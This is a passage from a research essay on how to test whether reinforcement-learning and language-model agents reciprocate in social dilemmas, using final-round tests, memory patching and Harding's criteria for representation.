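| Tit-for-tat | +1 | +1 |
| Grim | +1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | +1 | −1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | +1 |

With only the first history, researchers could not distinguish tit-for-tat, grim and Pavlov, and would conclude that tit-for-two-tats ignores its partner. Averaging across the two histories would give Pavlov a score of zero, the same as a strategy that always gives. Crayton asked the language model for each network's action after all 15 opponent histories of up to three rounds, and a test of reciprocity could use the same histories.

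These networks can't calibrate every test, because their inputs include neither payoffs nor any sign of which partner they are facing. Researchers would have to add those inputs and compile a payoff tracker. They could also add a unit that stores the partner's last act but isn't connected to the output. A probe should be able to decode the act from this unit, but patching the unit should not change the output.

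Crayton's results suggest scoring a method separately on finding a network's strategy and on finding the weights responsible for it. The language model recovered the state machine in 62 of 66 attempts, but when given networks with one altered output, it found the first wrong round in 5 of 18 attempts and repaired the network in 4.

### Three meanings of reciprocity

Suppose an agent passes every test described so far. Researchers could call it reciprocal, but they might mean any of three things.

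Reciprocity might mean a pattern of behaviour in which giving depends on what the partner gave. For example, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a strategy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which researchers discovered by training several agents together. The name refers to the pattern of play, whatever the reason for it.

Reciprocity might mean conditional giving as a means to future reward. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate, provided they give enough weight to the future. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) considers how an agent that learns only from its own reward could sustain cooperation, avoid exploitation and get a defecting partner to cooperate.

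Or they might mean that an agent values returning kindness for its own sake. Such an agent would repay a generous partner even if it expected nothing further. People seem to behave similarly. *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types of Pro-social Behavior* notes that people often cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, and lists strong reciprocity among the motives researchers have studied. It also cites two brain-imaging studies in which the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active during mutual cooperation with a partner than during play with a computer.

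That evidence has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning agents. Researchers could check whether an agent's critic predicts more reward after mutual giving, but a critic learns to predict whatever reward the designers specified. If that reward is the agent's own payoff, a high prediction may reflect only expected future gifts.

### Removing the chance of a return

Removing the agent's future rounds with a partner tests whether it gives to get later reward. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and each round has a 70% chance of leading to another. Giving lowers the agent's reward by 1 and brings back an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 in the next round. If the agent knows the round is the last, giving still lowers its reward by 1 but brings nothing back. An agent that gives only to get later gifts should then refuse to give, whatever its partner did, and the effect of the partner's last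 act should fall from 0.440 to zero.

Evidence of reciprocity has to come from a round that the agent knows is the last, when cooperating can't bring it later benefits. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 70% chance of continuing after each round, and the prompt tells it to consider its long-run interest. Its cooperation could therefore always be an investment in later rounds.

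In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on mice by removing the benefit of working together. Pairs of mice learned to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to receive water. In a control experiment, each mouse received water for its own pokes regardless of what the other did, and coordination was no better than chance. The mice in the main experiment therefore probably coordinated because they needed to do so to get water.

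If an agent's response disappears in the final round, that is evidence that it gives to get later reward, although it may simply have learned to refuse late in a game. Researchers can help separate these explanations by introducing a partner that can no longer act, which they can do at any point in the game. No other agent should be watching, because in games like Baker's, where agents observe each other's play, an onlooker might give something back even if the partner can't.

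If the response persists in the final round, future reward doesn't explain that gift, but training may still explain the behaviour. The reciprocator would respond the same way in the final round as in any other, because its formula depends only on its partner's trace. An agent that never met a known final round in training had no chance to learn to refuse in one. Researchers should therefore train agents on games with known and unknown endings, and check that the agents use the round number in other decisions. Even then, the response might be a habit that further training would remove.

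To return kindness, an agent would also have to respond, to some degree, to why its partner acted. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies games in which chance reverses some actions, so a partner that meant to give may appear to refuse. The paper argues that agents retaliate too much in these games because standard formulations record only the executed actions, not the intentions behind them. A recurrent agent might learn to overlook a single refusal from a partner with a good record. But it could do this only because such partners usually give in the next round, without representing what the partner intended.

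Another test would make giving lower the partner's payoff by 3 instead of raising it, and let the agent observe the change. An agent that aimed to return a benefit should then stop giving, while one that had only learned to repeat its partner's action would continue.

The reciprocator shows why even a complete causal account of conditional giving can't establish that an agent values returning kindness. It meets all six requirements, and we know its entire mechanism, which is one stored number for each partner and one formula. Nothing in it represents the partner's welfare or places value on repaying a gift. Some philosophers might reply that valuing something is nothing more than having a rich enough set of dispositions. On that view, how an agent behaves in final rounds, with helpless partners and with reversed gifts would be relevant, but the six requirements cover none of these.

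### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers have asked more generally when an internal state represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a test for each of the three criteria mentioned earlier:

- **Information:** a probe that predicts the property well enough on new inputs is sufficient evidence.
- **Use:** erasing the information should make performance worse in a way that fits the property.
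- **Misrepresentation:** when the activations are wrong about the property, correcting them should improve performance in a way that fits the property.

The test for use has two conditions. An intervention a on the hidden state h must make the probes less certain about the property,

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This must hold for every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble how the rest of the network reads the information. The intervention must also leave probes for other properties almost unchanged. For a donation agent, those other properties would include the round number, the agent's own past actions and its income. But income and the partner's conduct match in ordinary play, so erasing one also disturbs probes for the other. Harding mentions testing on inputs where correlated properties come apart, which here would mean episodes with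 missing gifts.

The requirement that performance change in a fitting way rules out general damage as evidence. In one of Harding's examples, a language model choosing a verb for a singular subject gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Erasing whether the subject is singular should move these probabilities towards 50% each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its performance would be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had been using the erased property. Similarly, erasing a donation agent's record should make the agent treat gifts and refusals alike, and a general fall in giving isn't enough.

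The agent can misrepresent what its partner did, and these errors allow another test. Suppose the partner gives three times but a faulty sensor reports the third gift as a refusal. The reciprocator then stores a trace of 0.375 instead of the correct 0.875, and gives with probability 0.378. Writing the correct value into its memory should raise this probability to 0.818. If it does, the faulty record explains why the agent treated a generous partner badly.

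Harding's tests measure performance, which can mislead in a social dilemma when a correction, like an erasure, changes how much the agent gives. Researchers should instead check whether the correction makes the agent treat its partner more like it normally treats partners with the same true record.

Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition, and others dispute them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion because, it argues, neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that tying a representation to one task makes claims about it less general. The second objection matters more here, because meeting the criteria in the donation game would show only that a component represents the partner's giving in that game.

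### Moral concepts without language

A positive result would be relevant to the claim that agents trained without language can acquire moral concepts. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness, and words can affect how they play. According to Crayton, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* that certain words trigger a circuit that suppresses equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the circuit disengages when the labels are neutral.

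An agent that learned only from observations and rewards could not have copied its reciprocity from human writing. It would have learned from the games it played to track how a partner had treated it and to give accordingly. But its designers would still have chosen those games, and training an agent with tit-for-tat partners, for instance, rewards it for giving conditionally.

A concept of fairness would plausibly require more than this. An agent that had one should be able to apply it to how two other agents treat each other, even when the agent itself has nothing to gain. It should also be able to apply the concept to its own conduct and in games where helping takes another form. A record that affects one action in one game might not enable the agent to do any of this. Meeting Harding's criteria wouldn't show that the agent has the concept, because those criteria concern components of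 a system and not the system as a whole.

Researchers could train an agent on both the donation game and the orchard, then copy its record of a generous partner from the donation game into the orchard. If the agent then left more apples for that partner, the record would be affecting more than a single learned action. That would be better evidence of a general concept of generosity, though the agent might still be using the concept only to predict which partners will repay it.

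### Links that existing studies supply

A three-query search of preprints found no study that completes this chain in an agent playing a social dilemma, but the search was too limited to establish that none exists. Several studies supply individual links.

The behaviour of Baker's agents comes closest to causal evidence of reciprocity. In a social dilemma, they usually treated a new partner the way they had seen it treat a third agent. The tests changed the partner's conduct but did not directly change the agents' internal records.

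Mon-Williams and colleagues decoded partners' abilities from recurrent agents that shared a goal with those partners. They suggest starting an agent with its final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner, to see whether it adapts faster than an agent with a blank memory. That would test whether the memory is useful, but it would copy everything in the memory, not only the information about the partner.

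Similar work exists on language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) fits linear probes for an opponent's strategy and also asks the models to state it, so the two can be compared. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained a probe to detect whether the opponent in a prompt's history had kept to the game's equilibrium action or repeatedly deviated from it. They also clamped the model's activations along a "cooperation" direction, replacing their component in that direction with a fixed value. The same operation would hold a record of the opponent's history fixed.

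Experiments that altered agents' internal activity have linked it to social behaviour, mostly in tasks without a conflict of interest. Zhang and colleagues made chasers less effective by removing activity that varied with their partners' activity, and Grupen changed teams' performance by overwriting estimates of teammates. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of artificial agents to coordinate for a shared reward. Training strengthened the representation of partner information in the agents' recurrent networks and produced units that encoded decisions to hold or proceed. Disrupting these units impaired cooperation. But the units encode the agent's own decisions, so this result doesn't by itself show that partner information led to those decisions.

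Agents like Baker's would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could let an agent watch partner A give three times and partner B refuse three times, without playing against either, so that it received no income from them. They would then find its records of the two partners and swap them. If a reciprocator kept the same kind of trace for partners it had watched as for those it had played, it would give to A with probability 0.818 and to B with probability 0.119 before the swap, and these probabilities would be reversed afterwards.
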